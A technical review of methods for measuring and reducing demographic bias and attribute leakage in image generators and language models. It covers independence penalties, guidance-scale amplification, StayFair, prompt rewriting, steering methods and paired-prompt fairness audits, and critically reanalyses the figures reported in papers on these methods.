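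However, the colours of the 4s in the training data have an entropy of about 3.0 bits, going by the shares above. CoInD's colours were thus less varied than those in the biased data, and the ordinary model's were much less varied. If the other digits behave like the 4 and all colours are equally common overall, the mutual information between digit and colour is 3.32 − 1.71 = 1.61 bits for the ordinary model, 0.69 bits for CoInD and about 0.32 bits for the training data. On these assumptions, the penalty reduced the mutual information by more than half but didn't bring it down to the level in the data.

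The penalty also doesn't set a target distribution. In another experiment, digit and colour were independent in the training data, but some colours were more common than others. When generating a "4", CoInD produced colours in roughly the same unequal proportions.

### Faces with a missing combination

Gaudi and colleagues also trained models on CelebA portraits with all smiling men removed, then used the models to generate smiling men. They compared CoInD with an ordinary diffusion model and with LACE, which trains a separate model for each attribute and adds the models' scores. They computed FID against real portraits of smiling men.

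| Method | Correct, both labels given | FID | Correct, scores added | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE | – | – | 24.20% | 80.40 |
| Ordinary model | 2.51% | 61.21 | 10.55% | 95.41 |
| CoInD | 8.63% | 43.97 | 8.79% | 43.76 |

They describe CoInD as better than the baselines on both accuracy and FID. That is true when the model receives both labels, but when the scores are added, CoInD is the least accurate of the three methods. LACE then gets the combination right almost three times as often as CoInD, but its images are considerably worse.

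CoInD's accuracy is so low that classifier errors alone could account for it. The smile classifier was 92.1% accurate. If it mistakes 7.9% of unsmiling faces for smiling ones, a generator that draws only unsmiling men would score about 8%. The good FID doesn't rule this out, because smiling and unsmiling men look much alike apart from the mouth.

Some evidence suggests that CoInD learned more than this. When Gaudi and colleagues gave the smile's part of the score more weight, the men in CoInD's example images smiled visibly and the classifier detected more smiles. As the weight increased, the ordinary model gave men long hair and makeup, which is leakage from "smiling" to gender.

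The same team had much better results with hair colour. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* reports that, when the training data contained no blond women, the penalty raised the share of images with the requested hair colour and gender from 41.33% to 85.43% and reduced the divergence from 1.68 to 0.36. Gaudi and colleagues suggest that smiles are hard to control because they occupy so little of the picture. Hair covers more of it, but the hair experiment also used smaller images, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

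Training a blond-hair classifier on images from the penalised model, instead of the ordinary model, also raised its accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender it classified least accurately, from 55.8% to 80.7%. Its overall accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.1%.

Gaudi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CelebA images that included no smiling men. The benefit of the penalty depended on how they combined the two attributes when generating images. When they added the scores for "smiling" and "male", 49.15% of images had the right combination with the penalty and 14.19% without it. When they used a single prompt for a smiling male celebrity, the figures were 58.57% and 56.57%. Most people type a single prompt, so the penalty would have made little difference to them in this experiment.

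### Splitting the latent code

Penalties can also apply to the code inside a variational autoencoder. Some earlier methods split this code into a part z_y for the requested attribute and a part z_a for the sensitive one, and penalised any dependence between them. *FADES* (Jang and Wang, 2024) points out that this can't fully succeed on biased data. If z_y determines hair colour and z_a determines gender, the two codes must be at least as dependent as hair colour and gender are. In the 1,000 portraits, hair colour and gender share 0.147 bit of information, so codes that share less can't both be accurate.

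FADES therefore adds a code z_r for the information that the attributes share, and another for everything else, such as the background. It predicts hair colour from z_y and z_r together, and gender from z_a and z_r together. Any remaining dependence should disappear once z_r is known. The measure of this is conditional mutual information. With ŷ as the predicted hair colour,

I(ŷ; a | z_r) = H(ŷ | z_r) − H(ŷ | a, z_r),

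where H is the average uncertainty that remains. The difference is how much a person's gender still reveals about the prediction when we already know z_r. It is zero only if the two are independent given z_r.

Jang and Wang estimate this within each training batch. They combine one portrait's shared code with the z_y codes of all the portraits in the batch and average the predictions, which gives H(ŷ|z_r). Repeating the calculation with only the portraits of the same gender gives H(ŷ|a,z_r). The full penalty averages this quantity with its counterpart for predicted gender and actual hair colour.

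Again there is a trivial solution, in which z_r contains everything about both attributes, the other codes are empty, and the penalty is zero. FADES discourages this with a term that rewards uncertainty when the model predicts either attribute from z_r without the matching code.

Jang and Wang tested whether the codes could handle unfamiliar combinations of digit and colour. They trained on a dataset in which 70% of the digits had an assigned colour, then reconstructed digits with random colours. Classifiers recovered the right digit from 93.46% of the FADES reconstructions and the right colour from 95.31%. No other method exceeded 87.33% for digits. The codes therefore separated the two attributes fairly well, but each reconstruction starts from an image that already shows both, so the test doesn't measure leakage in new samples.

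In the other main test, a classifier used z_y to predict whether a person in CelebA was smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute. FADES had 91.8% accuracy and the smallest gap in equalized odds, 0.032. Its demographic parity gap was 0.125, while an older, less accurate method had a gap of 0.071.

*CAD-VAE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four codes with a different penalty. One extra classifier predicts the requested attribute from z_a, and another predicts the sensitive attribute from z_y. The encoder learns to make both predictions as uncertain as possible. A further term encourages z_r to contain only what the attributes share.

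Ma and colleagues say that this minimises conditional mutual information directly, but their derivation doesn't establish that. It replaces the uncertainty given z_a and z_r with the uncertainty given z_a alone, which yields only a lower bound on the quantity they want to reduce, and lowering that bound need not lower the quantity. With the two coins, z_a could be one coin and z_r whether they match. Then z_a and z_r together determine the other coin, although z_a alone gives no information about it.

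In their experiments, the method did better than FADES. When 95% of the training digits had their assigned colour, a classifier based on the codes was 86.7% accurate, compared with 78.2% for FADES, and its demographic parity gap was 0.167, compared with 0.201. On CelebA, they report a parity gap of 0.065, compared with 0.135 for FADES. An earlier version of the paper, *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), gave 0.112 for the same test and the same figures for the competing methods, so the size of the advantage on CelebA is uncertain.

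These numbers come from classifiers. The closest thing to a leakage test is an example using one portrait. StyleCLIP, a text-driven image editor, changed the person's apparent gender when prompted for a dancer with long blond hair. Adding CAD-VAE largely prevented this.

To generate new images without leakage, one would also have to draw z_r independently of the request, as Hu and Li draw their confounder u. Otherwise the shared code reintroduces the association. But z_r also helps determine the requested attribute, so fixing it in advance may make the request less effective.

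### A penalty on the distribution of outputs

*Conditionally Independent Data Generation* (Ahuja, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that penalises dependence in the generated data itself. The goal is a GAN whose outputs satisfy a chosen independence condition, for example that income is independent of gender among people with the same education.

Ahuja and colleagues replace each generated income label with a random one chosen without regard to gender. One discriminator is trained to distinguish generated labels from random ones using the person's education, and a second is also given the person's gender. If income is independent of gender once education is known, the second discriminator will do no better than the first. They prove that, for a large class of divergences, the two do equally well only if this independence holds. They therefore penalise the squared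 difference between the two discriminators' losses, and use a third discriminator to keep the generated data close to the original.

They tested a simplified version on census records, where the generator produced only the income label. Without the penalty, the rates of predicted high income for women and men differed by 38.2 percentage points at the education level with the largest gap. The strongest penalty reduced this gap by 23.7 points and lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. They acknowledge that GANs are unstable and hard to train, and that their method has the same problems.

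Without a condition such as education, the same penalty would enforce independence across outputs. One discriminator would receive only the gender of each generated person, and the other would also receive the request. This targets leakage more directly than CoInD does. However, training would need a reliable attribute classifier for the images, and Ahuja and colleagues' experiments didn't include images.

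### Are the attributes causally unrelated?

CoInD assumes that neither attribute influences the other and that each produces its own part of the image, so any correlation between them in the training data must come from selection or an unobserved common cause. These assumptions hold for the coloured digits because the experimenters assigned the colours. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* acknowledges that attributes may be causally related in practice and limits its method to cases where they aren't.

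For faces, whether the penalty helps depends on the direction of the causal effect. If women bleach their hair more often than men do, gender should still be independent of the request "blond", so the penalty helps. Suppose instead that the user asks for a man. In the 1,000 portraits, 10% of the men are blond, compared with 30% of all people. If gender influences hair colour and nothing confounds the two, 10% is the correct interventional answer, and making the attributes independent would move the share of blond men towards 30%.

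The penalty can't treat these requests differently, because swapping y and a leaves its formula unchanged. A developer may still prefer 30%, but would then be choosing a target distribution, not correcting a spurious correlation. For other pairs, such as age and grey hair, independence would remove a correlation that most users expect. Since CoInD works on pairs of attributes, the developer could leave such pairs out of the penalty.

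FADES and CAD-VAE avoid the assumption by putting everything the attributes share into z_r, regardless of the cause, so this shared code doesn't separate biology from custom. In both papers' examples, changing the gender codes together with z_r added makeup to women and mustaches to men. Jang and Wang count a woman with a mustache as an unnatural result, whereas *Causal-Adapter* treats a woman with a beard as a successful edit.

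## Guidance strength and prompt changes in text-to-image models

Most users of a text-to-image model can't retrain it, but they write the prompt and can often set the guidance scale, w. Both affect leakage. A higher guidance scale makes images follow the prompt more closely and also tends to strengthen the associations the model has learned for that prompt.

### How guidance amplifies an association

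A guided diffusion model aims for the distribution

p_w(x|y) ∝ p(x) p(y|x)^w,

where p(x) is the distribution of images without any request and p(y|x) is the probability that image x fits the request. At w = 0, the request has no effect. At w = 1, Bayes' rule turns the formula into p(x|y), the ordinary conditional distribution. Larger values favour images that fit the request especially clearly.

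To sample from this distribution, the model needs its score:

s_w(x|y) = s(x) + w ∇ log p(y|x).

In classifier guidance, the last term comes from a separate classifier trained on noisy images. Text-to-image models usually use classifier-free guidance instead. By Bayes' rule, ∇ log p(y|x) equals s(x|y) − s(x), so the model can run twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty "null" prompt. The difference between the two outputs is then multiplied by w. The default scale is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 4.0 for FLUX.2. Some papers, including the one by Roos and colleagues, write 1 + w where this formula has w, so their scale of 0 is a scale of 1 here.

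In the 1,000 portraits, half the women and a tenth of the men are blond. Suppose that a half-finished image already shows the person's gender but not yet their hair colour. Then p(blond|x) is 0.5 for every woman and 0.1 for every man, and the share of men for "blond" is

0.5 × 0.1^w / (0.5 × 0.1^w + 0.5 × 0.5^w) = 1 / (1 + 5^w).

| Guidance scale w | Men for "blond" | Men for "not blond" | Difference (points) |
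|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 64.3% | 47.6 |
| 2 | 3.8% | 76.4% | 72.6 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 85.4% | 84.6 |

At w = 7.5, only about one blond person in 175,000 would be a man. Real models are less extreme because p(blond|x) varies within each gender. If hair colour were clear in every image, p(blond|x) would always be 0 or 1, and raising it to a higher power would change nothing. Guidance amplifies the association because it also acts on noisy images, in which gender can be visible before hair colour and help predict it.

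### Separating guidance bias from model bias

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, divide a generator's distance from its target distribution q into two parts:

p_w(a|y) − q(a|y) = [p_w(a|y) − p_ref(a|y)] + [p_ref(a|y) − q(a|y)].

The first bracket is the guidance bias, the change in the share from its value at a reference scale, normally w = 1. The second is the model bias, the gap from the target that already exists at the reference scale. For the blond portraits at w = 3 and a target of 50% men, the total bias is −49.2 points, with −15.9 from guidance and −33.3 from the model. Eliminating the guidance bias would therefore leave about two thirds of the shortfall.

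One experiment isolated the guidance bias using digits coloured red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% to 80% across the ten digits. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the generated shares differed from the training shares by about 2 percentage points, and the gap widened as w increased. About two thirds of the change occurred between the two lowest scales. When a classifier trained on data with the colours reversed guided the same diffusion model, the shares moved in the opposite direction. This is good evidence that the guidance term determines the direction of the amplification.

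Their method, StayFair, starts from a condition under which the shares don't depend on w. Let f(x) be the classifier's estimate of how well an image fits the request. Then

p_w(man)/p_w(woman) = [p_0(man)/p_0(woman)] × E[f^w | man] / E[f^w | woman],

where E is the average over the images of each gender before guidance. The shares stay constant if the last ratio is 1 for every w. Giving men and women the same average f isn't enough. For example, suppose that f is 0.3 for every man, 0.1 for half the women and 0.5 for the other half. Both averages are 0.3, so men keep their 50% share at w = 1. At w = 2, the averages of f² are 0.09 for men and 0.13 for women, and the share of men falls to 41%. At w = 3 it is 30%.

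The condition is therefore that f has the same distribution for men and women at every noise level, which Kim and colleagues call strong demographic parity. This guarantees constant shares of men and women in p_w, but a real sampler only approximates p_w. For an idealised Gaussian case, they prove that the shares are also constant in the sampler's outputs.

The classifier version of StayFair pairs the guidance classifier's outputs for men with its outputs for women at similar noise levels, and adds a training penalty for differences within pairs. In tests on CelebA, the guidance strength w varied from 0 to 13. For "blond", the gap between the highest and lowest female share was 39.2 points with an ordinary classifier and 12.4 with StayFair. Two standard ways of making the classifier fairer left gaps of 32.9 and 29.2 points. For "smiling", StayFair reduced the gap from 20.6 points to 3.5.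 The fair Intra-FID also improved for both requests.

In this experiment, the diffusion model received no request, so at w = 0 it produced women in roughly their overall share of the portraits. Keeping that share the same for every request would satisfy the independence criterion. The classifier version can therefore remove leakage as well as its amplification, although a 12.4-point range for hair colour shows that some leakage remained.

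Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to train, so StayFair changes the null (empty) prompt. It adds α times the direction from "female" to "male" to the null prompt's vector. The guidance formula subtracts the null score, so shifting the null prompt towards men makes guidance push the images towards women. For each prompt, StayFair searches for the α at which the lowest and highest guidance scales give about the same share of women.

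On FLUX.2, with prompts for 33 occupations and scales from 1 to 5, this reduced the average range from 15.9 to 8.4 points. Scores for image quality and prompt match hardly changed. Each share came from 100 images, and sampling error tends to inflate a maximum-minus-minimum range, so part of the remaining 8.4 points may be noise.

The outputs were still very skewed with StayFair. At each occupation's worst guidance scale, the female share was on average 36.0 percentage points from 50%, compared with 44.3 under ordinary guidance, so the majority gender still made up about 86% of the images. StayFair's reference is the conditional model at w = 1, which has already learned to depict engineers mostly as men, and StayFair mainly keeps that share from growing.

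The search also needs many images for each new prompt. A faster version generates five images at the lowest scale and five at the highest, then looks up an α that worked for similar prompts. In tests on Stable Diffusion 3 with unseen prompts, the range was 9.9 points with ordinary guidance, 8.6 with the faster version and 7.8 with the full search. The average distance from equal shares was 38.8 points with ordinary guidance, 35.8 with the faster version and 34.4 with the full search.

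In a test with four racial groups, guidance increased the largest group's share for some occupations and reduced it for others. StayFair reduced the range from 20.2 to 16.0 points.

### Why male majorities grow more

The portrait example also shows how the null prompt affects the direction of amplification. If p(y|x) is constant within each gender, the odds of getting a woman at scale w are

odds_w = odds_1 × (odds_1 / odds_null)^(w − 1),

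where odds_1 are the odds for the prompt at w = 1 and odds_null are the odds for the null prompt. Guidance therefore moves the female share away from that of the null prompt, and not necessarily away from 50%.

Suppose the null prompt produces 63% women and the prompt for some occupation produces 55% at w = 1. At w = 4, the formula gives 31% women, so stronger guidance has reversed the majority. If the null prompt were balanced, raising w to 4 would instead increase the occupation's share of women from 55% to 69%.

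Kim and colleagues found this pattern in both FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3. They compared the lowest and highest guidance scales on four prompts for each of 25 occupations, which they grouped by majority gender in the US workforce. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share for 96.2% of the prompts for male-majority occupations, compared with 39.6% for female-majority ones. The gap was much smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, at 75.0% and 70.8%. When the majority's share grew on FLUX.2, it rose by an average of 18.2 points for men and 13.1 for women.

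A curve fitted to the results showed no net change for prompts whose images started at 63% women on FLUX.2 and 61% on Stable Diffusion 3. Kim and colleagues conclude that the null prompts of both models lean female. When they shifted these prompts towards men, the points of no change moved to 50% and 52%, and the asymmetry shrank. This supports their explanation, although some asymmetry remained on FLUX.2.

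The training data isn't public, so they can't say why the null prompts lean female, but they suggest developers may have rebalanced the data. If so, adding women to the training data has made some occupations look more male at the guidance scales people normally use. The effect may partly explain why an audit of 75 professions found exaggerated male majorities but no significant exaggeration of female ones. Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't share the pattern, because its point of no change lies on the male side.

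Autoguidance also avoids a biased null prompt. It replaces the null prompt's score with the score of a weaker model given the same prompt as the main model. Both scores then contain much of the same association, so less of it remains in their difference. According to Kim and colleagues, this lowers the guidance bias but improves the match with the prompt less than ordinary guidance does.

### Changing the model's weights

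Two widely used methods reduce the model bias itself. Shen and colleagues fine-tune the model toward a target distribution of the sensitive attribute. Each training step generates a batch of images, classifies the attribute in them, and adjusts the weights to bring the batch closer to the target. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), by Gandikota and colleagues, changes only the projections in the cross-attention layers, which carry information from the prompt into the image. To debias an occupation, UCE repeatedly generates test images, measures each group's share, and shifts the projections in proportion to the remaining gap.

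Fine-tuning can work very well for the attributes it targets. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) lists published results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a discrepancy score that is zero when the shares match the target. Shen's fine-tuning method reduced the score from 0.564 to 0.050 for gender and from 0.558 to 0.198 for race, but left it almost unchanged for age, at 0.746. FID worsened from 120.1 to 161.5.

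*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) reports mixed results for UCE on Stable Diffusion 2.1. UCE reduced racial imbalance from 0.63 to 0.50, but gender imbalance was 0.90 with UCE and 0.85 without it.

Shen's fine-tuning and UCE both debias the model at one guidance scale, and the bias partly returns when a user picks another. The StayFair experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 debiased at w = 7.5 and varied the scale from 2.5 to 12.5. Across these scales, the female share still varied by an average of 19.3 points after Shen's fine-tuning and 13.2 after UCE. StayFair can start from the debiased model's prediction at the scale used for debiasing and apply the shifted null prompt only to the difference between that scale and the user's. This reduced the average variation to 9.4 points for Shen's fine-tuning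 and 7.6 for UCE.

An alternative is to debias the model at every guidance scale. Training a separate model for each of the five scales left a range of 17.9 points for fine-tuning and increased it to 30.6 for UCE, because each model had a different remaining bias. Fine-tuning one model with randomly chosen scales reduced the range to 12.0 points, but the average distance from equal shares rose from 14.1 to 16.5 points.

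### Adding a demographic instruction to the prompt

The weight changes above try to remove an association, so that the prompt "a doctor" no longer implies a gender or race. One can also leave the association in place and tell the model whom to draw. The system picks a group a from the target distribution q, adds it to the prompt and generates an image. The outputs then follow

Σ_a q(a|y) p(x | prompt for y and a).

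As with a generator that takes both attributes as inputs, the shares are correct if the model follows the instruction.

But the model still associates doctors with men, so anyone who types "a doctor" without this system will get the old skew. Someone also has to decide which prompts should receive an instruction, and Google's tuning of Gemini failed at this. The pictures produced by "a Black doctor" may also differ from the pictures of Black doctors produced by "a doctor", because caption writers mention a person's race more in some contexts than in others, and the model learns those contexts too.

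Nizam and Davis tested a system that takes a declared target share, q_a, for each group a. Given a budget of N images, it writes a separate prompt for each group and allocates about q_a × N images to it. They sorted skin tones into three bins and measured error as the sum of squared differences from equal shares. Across 30 occupations, the average error on one version of Stable Diffusion fell from 0.129 to 0.030. An error of 0.125 corresponds to one bin being 25 percentage points too high and another 25 too low, while 12 points each way gives about 0.029. In high-status occupations, the share of images showing the two darkest of six skin types rose from under 2% to 30%. Three other models also moved closer to equal shares, including DALL-E 2, whose weights aren't public.

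The wording of the instructions strongly affects the results. EntiGen, an older method that uses fixed prompt variations, increased the error to 0.378 because 77.9% of its images for high-status occupations showed people with dark skin, against a target of 33.3%. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions often mention dark skin but rarely light skin, so asking for light skin has little effect. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't fully account for their better results, because their own prompts also name demographic groups. A system that checks the generated images and adjusts its prompts would be safer than one that assumes the prompts will work.

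**Knowledge-graph refinement.** *KG-FairDiff* (2026) proposes rewriting prompts with a knowledge graph of about 1,200 statements about stereotypes, counter-stereotypes and cultural practices. The system retrieves the five statements closest to the prompt, and GPT-4o uses them to write a new version. GPT-4o then rates the new version for bias and inclusiveness, and the system accepts it if the rating is high enough and the text remains similar to the original. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

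The results depend on the image generator. The effective number of racial groups, which is 7 if all seven groups are equally common and 1 if there is only one, changed as follows:

| Generator | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-2512 | 1.56 | 2.82 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.21 | 2.63 |
| SD Lightning | 3.38 | 3.92 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 3.97 | 3.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.55 | 3.28 |
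| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.73 | 3.19 |

Racial balance improved on the first three models and worsened on the three proprietary ones, which were more balanced to begin with. The paper suggests that the new prompts conflict with the generators' built-in diversity and safety filters, but doesn't test this. It also doesn't compare the results with those from prompts GPT-4o rewrote without the graph, so the graph's contribution is unclear. GPT-4o's favorable ratings are weak evidence of success because it rated prompts it had written itself, without access to the images.

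### Steering the image while it forms

A system can also give the instruction during generation, without changing the prompt. Fair Diffusion, by Friedrich and colleagues, looks up the recorded bias for a concept such as "nurse" and adds a second guidance term that pushes each image towards an assigned group. In the StayFair experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its female shares differed from 50% by an average of 5.4 points, compared with 14.1 for Shen's fine-tuning and 18.0 for UCE. Assigning a gender to each image therefore worked considerably better than trying to remove the association between the concept and gender.

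Fair Diffusion became less reliable at high guidance scales, because the prompt's influence grew and outweighed the guidance towards the assigned gender. Weak Guidance, which instead adds the gender to the model's conditioning input, failed at low scales, where the model follows that input less closely. Shifting the null prompt away from the assigned gender reduced the average distance to 3.8 points for Fair Diffusion and 2.9 for Weak Guidance.

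Kim, Kim and Baik propose **text embedding steering**, which adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt. During a window of denoising steps, the method estimates what the finished image will look like and uses CLIP, a model that scores how well images match texts, to compare this estimate with descriptions such as "a male person" and "a female person". It then changes the prompt's vectors to bring the image closer to its assigned group. Two further terms keep the requested profession recognisable and the vectors near their original values.

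On Stable Diffusion 2.1, this method reduced the imbalance from 0.85 to 0.26 for gender and from 0.63 to 0.15 for race. The experiment covered only six professions, but it was repeated five times and used FairFace rather than CLIP to label the images, so the method wasn't used to evaluate its own results. Early changes affected the whole picture, while late ones mostly affected details.

**Batch-level guidance.** *Debias Anything* steers a whole batch of images together and takes into account which group each image already resembles, which the methods so far do not. Suppose ten images for "nurse" are being generated and the target is equal numbers of men and women. At each step, the method ranks the images by how male they look so far, then pushes the top five towards "a man" and the others towards "a woman". Most images therefore don't need to change much.

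D'Audiffret and colleagues rank unfinished images using a small network, trained once per generator, that predicts from the generator's internal activations how an image-text encoder would represent the finished picture. A user can then describe any attribute in words, without labelled examples. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the discrepancy fell from 0.564 to 0.200 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.206 for age and from 0.558 to 0.195 for race. Several methods with labelled data did better on one attribute, but none got below 0.21 on all three.

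The method can only push images towards something the generator can draw, and male nurses remained hard to produce. It also controls proportions within a batch, so it has no obvious use for someone who generates one image at a time. The results come from single runs.

### Changes to the rest of the picture

A model can generate groups in the right proportions but still show them in different surroundings. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, prompted Stable Diffusion for the "face of successful man with his house" and got men from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. The debiasing methods UCE and Interpret Diffusion added Black and Indian men, but also changed the houses' materials and architecture, placing some racial groups in run-down homes. Debiasing had exposed a second association, between race and wealth, which an audit that only counts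 faces would miss.

Their remedy, Entanglement-Free Attention, limits the change to the person. It picks a group at random and adds that group's description to the image through the cross-attention layers. A small network determines where in the picture the description takes effect. During training, one penalty discourages any effect outside the person's outline, and another discourages changes when the person already shows the attribute. They report that this preserves the rest of the picture better than earlier methods do. The method wouldn't help with associations within the outline, such as clothing.

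Other methods may also avoid unwanted changes. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows pictures of CEOs, firefighters and nurses whose age, race or gender changes while their clothes, pose and background stay the same. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

The method in *Debias Anything* had two other side effects. In examples from a face generator, steering for gender turned every head to face the camera. Adding a second guidance term that rewards unusual images restored some of the variety. There was also leakage between two sensitive attributes, as steering for eyeglasses changed the share of men and women.

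Similarity to the original image is a poor measure of side effects on its own, because a method that does nothing would get a perfect score. In the gender test by Kim, Kim and Baik, UCE's images were the most similar to the originals, with a CLIP similarity of 87.94 compared with 75.62 for text embedding steering, but UCE hadn't improved the gender balance. A better test would compare the surroundings of different groups after debiasing, for example by checking whether Black and white men are shown with equally expensive houses. Nizam and Davis didn't check whether their skin-tone instructions changed clothing or settings, and leave this question for future work.

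Rewritten prompts can also make an audit less reliable. With the prompts from *KG-FairDiff*, the classifier found 395 fewer faces in one comparison on Stable Diffusion. *KG-FairDiff* attributes this to more varied compositions and to a face detector that misses more non-Western faces. If the detector misses some groups more often, those groups' measured shares will be wrong.

### Auditing many guidance scales

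The shares can change with the guidance scale w, so an audit at the default setting isn't enough. Testing eight scales takes eight times as many images as testing one. In *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) try to avoid generating most of them.

For a fixed prompt, they generate images at several guidance scales w and use CLIP to score how masculine the person looks at every denoising step. They then train a small transformer to predict how this score develops for a given w. The transformer handles one number per step instead of a whole image, so a simulated run takes 0.259 seconds, compared with 5.035 seconds for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

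This figure leaves out the time needed to generate the training data. Each prompt required 6,000 images, from 1,000 noise seeds at six scales, with 4,800 used for training and the rest for validation. At 5.035 seconds per image, generating them takes about 8.4 hours. Auditing eight scales with 1,000 images each would take 11.2 hours directly and about 9.0 hours with the transformer, not counting the time to train it and score the intermediate steps. The method therefore saves a lot of time only if the audit covers many more scales or samples.

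They tested the transformer on three prompts at eight scales that it hadn't seen in training. In 18 of the 24 cases, its scores differed from the real ones by no more than expected from sampling error. The largest average difference, on a score from 0 to 1, was 0.093 for the scientist prompt at w = 20, nearly as large as the 0.10 deviation they allow in their audit. Their confidence intervals are too narrow because they account for sampling error but not for the transformer's mistakes.

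They audited Stable Diffusion 1.5 with and without StayFair, looking for the scale at which the average masculinity score was furthest from 0.5:

| Prompt | Largest deviation, standard guidance | Largest deviation, StayFair |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367–0.468 | 0.162–0.263 |
| Librarian | 0.405–0.506 | 0.338–0.439 |
| Scientist | 0.068–0.168 | 0.041–0.142 |

StayFair clearly helped with lawyers, but both lawyers and librarians still failed the audit. The result for scientists was inconclusive with either method. The intervals for lawyers are far enough from 0.10 that the transformer's errors are unlikely to change the result. A conclusive result for scientists would probably require generating more real images.

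## Language model responses when only the demographic detail changes

In the cases so far, the sensitive attribute appeared in the output. When somebody asks a language model for advice, the attribute is often in the prompt instead, as a name, a pronoun or a remark such as "I'm a woman in my sixties". For many questions, the response should be invariant to that detail, as in the earlier example about a daughter who is good at maths.

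### How a paired-prompt audit works

Auditors test this criterion with pairs of prompts:

1. Write a template T with a slot for a demographic expression, and choose the shared content c, such as a list of symptoms and the question "Should I see a doctor?"
2. Fill the slot in two ways. This gives the prompts t = T(c,a) and t′ = T(c,a′), which differ only in the demographic expression and any grammar that depends on it.
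3. Sample several responses to each prompt with the same model and settings.
4. Reduce each response to the behaviour of interest, such as whether it recommends a doctor.
5. Compare how often each behaviour occurs under the two prompts.

Step 4 is necessary because a model rarely words its advice the same way twice, even if the prompt doesn't change.

A model's answers can also vary between runs of the same prompt. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite an experiment by Bellibatlu and colleagues that re-ran unchanged prompts on six models in a clinical setting. Depending on the model, 2.5% to 23.7% of the repeated runs led to a different action. If swapping a patient's gender changes 10% of a model's answers, this could be a large effect or none at all, depending on how often that model's answers change when the prompt stays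 the same.

Suppose a model recommends a doctor in 70% of runs for a man and 60% for a woman. If each prompt is run once, the two answers will differ 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46% of the time, which is the flip rate. But two runs for the man differ 42% of the time and two for the woman 48%, so random noise alone produces an average of 45%. The flip rate is only one point above this noise, although the recommendation rates differ by ten points. In general, the flip rate exceeds the noise by the square of the difference in recommendation rates, (p − p′)². Flip rates are therefore a weak test when the runs are independent, and comparing the recommendation rates is better. Using the same random seed for both prompts, as Young and Matthews did, also reduces the noise.

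A stricter test compares the effect of changing the demographic detail with the effect of a harmless rewording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers, compared with 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence. They also reanalysed a benchmark that had shown sensitivity to gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after they allowed for the effect of paraphrasing. The same approach did detect gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

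A model can be biased even if swapping gender changes its answers no more often than paraphrasing the prompt does. Paraphrases may change answers in both directions, while a gender swap could change just as many answers but mostly to women's disadvantage. Auditors therefore need to check the direction of the changes as well as their number.

### Three recent audits

**CAFFE.** In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) turned the paired design into a software test. The tester specifies the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and how similar the two responses must be. The framework, CAFFE, generates the prompts from 1,508 stereotypes, each stored as a topic (such as emotional sensitivity) and two groups (such as gay men and straight men). It generated twelve pairs of prompts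 for each combination of stereotype and purpose, and with four purposes the total was 72,384 pairs.

Parziale and colleagues tested a sample of 10,858 pairs on three models. A model failed a test if the similarity of its responses to the pair was below 0.9. With latent semantic analysis, which measures similarity based on which words occur together, GPT-4o mini failed 75.05% of the tests, Mistral-7B 88.50% and LLaMA-2-7B 92.56%. With a measure based on the language model BERT, each model failed less than 10% of the tests.

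Parziale and colleagues chose latent semantic analysis because it found the most failures. But a measure that marked every pair as a failure would find even more, so this doesn't show that it is the most accurate. They also don't report how often two responses to the same prompt would fail. Many of the questions are about the group itself, such as how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men, so good answers may differ. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often these models are unfair. The paper acknowledges that not every difference is a fairness problem and leaves the final judgement to the tester.

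In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues asked an older version of GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B for career advice. Each of 30 requests began with a description such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". The descriptions covered all eight combinations of two ages, two genders and US-born or immigrant. Neither model refused any request, so the researchers compared the tone of the advice.

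GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", for younger US-born men than for older US-born women (averages of 0.73 and 0.40, p = 0.012). Amiri-Margavi and colleagues define these averages as rates per 100 words, but every published average matches a whole number of words divided by 30 responses. The totals were therefore probably 22 hedging words for the men and 12 for the women.

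The study compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures, or 112 comparisons per model, without correcting for the number of tests. Five or six of these comparisons should have p-values below 0.05 by chance alone. A standard correction for just the 28 hedging comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0018. The study also generated only one response per prompt and identity, so it couldn't measure variation between runs. The paper describes the results as exploratory, which seems right.

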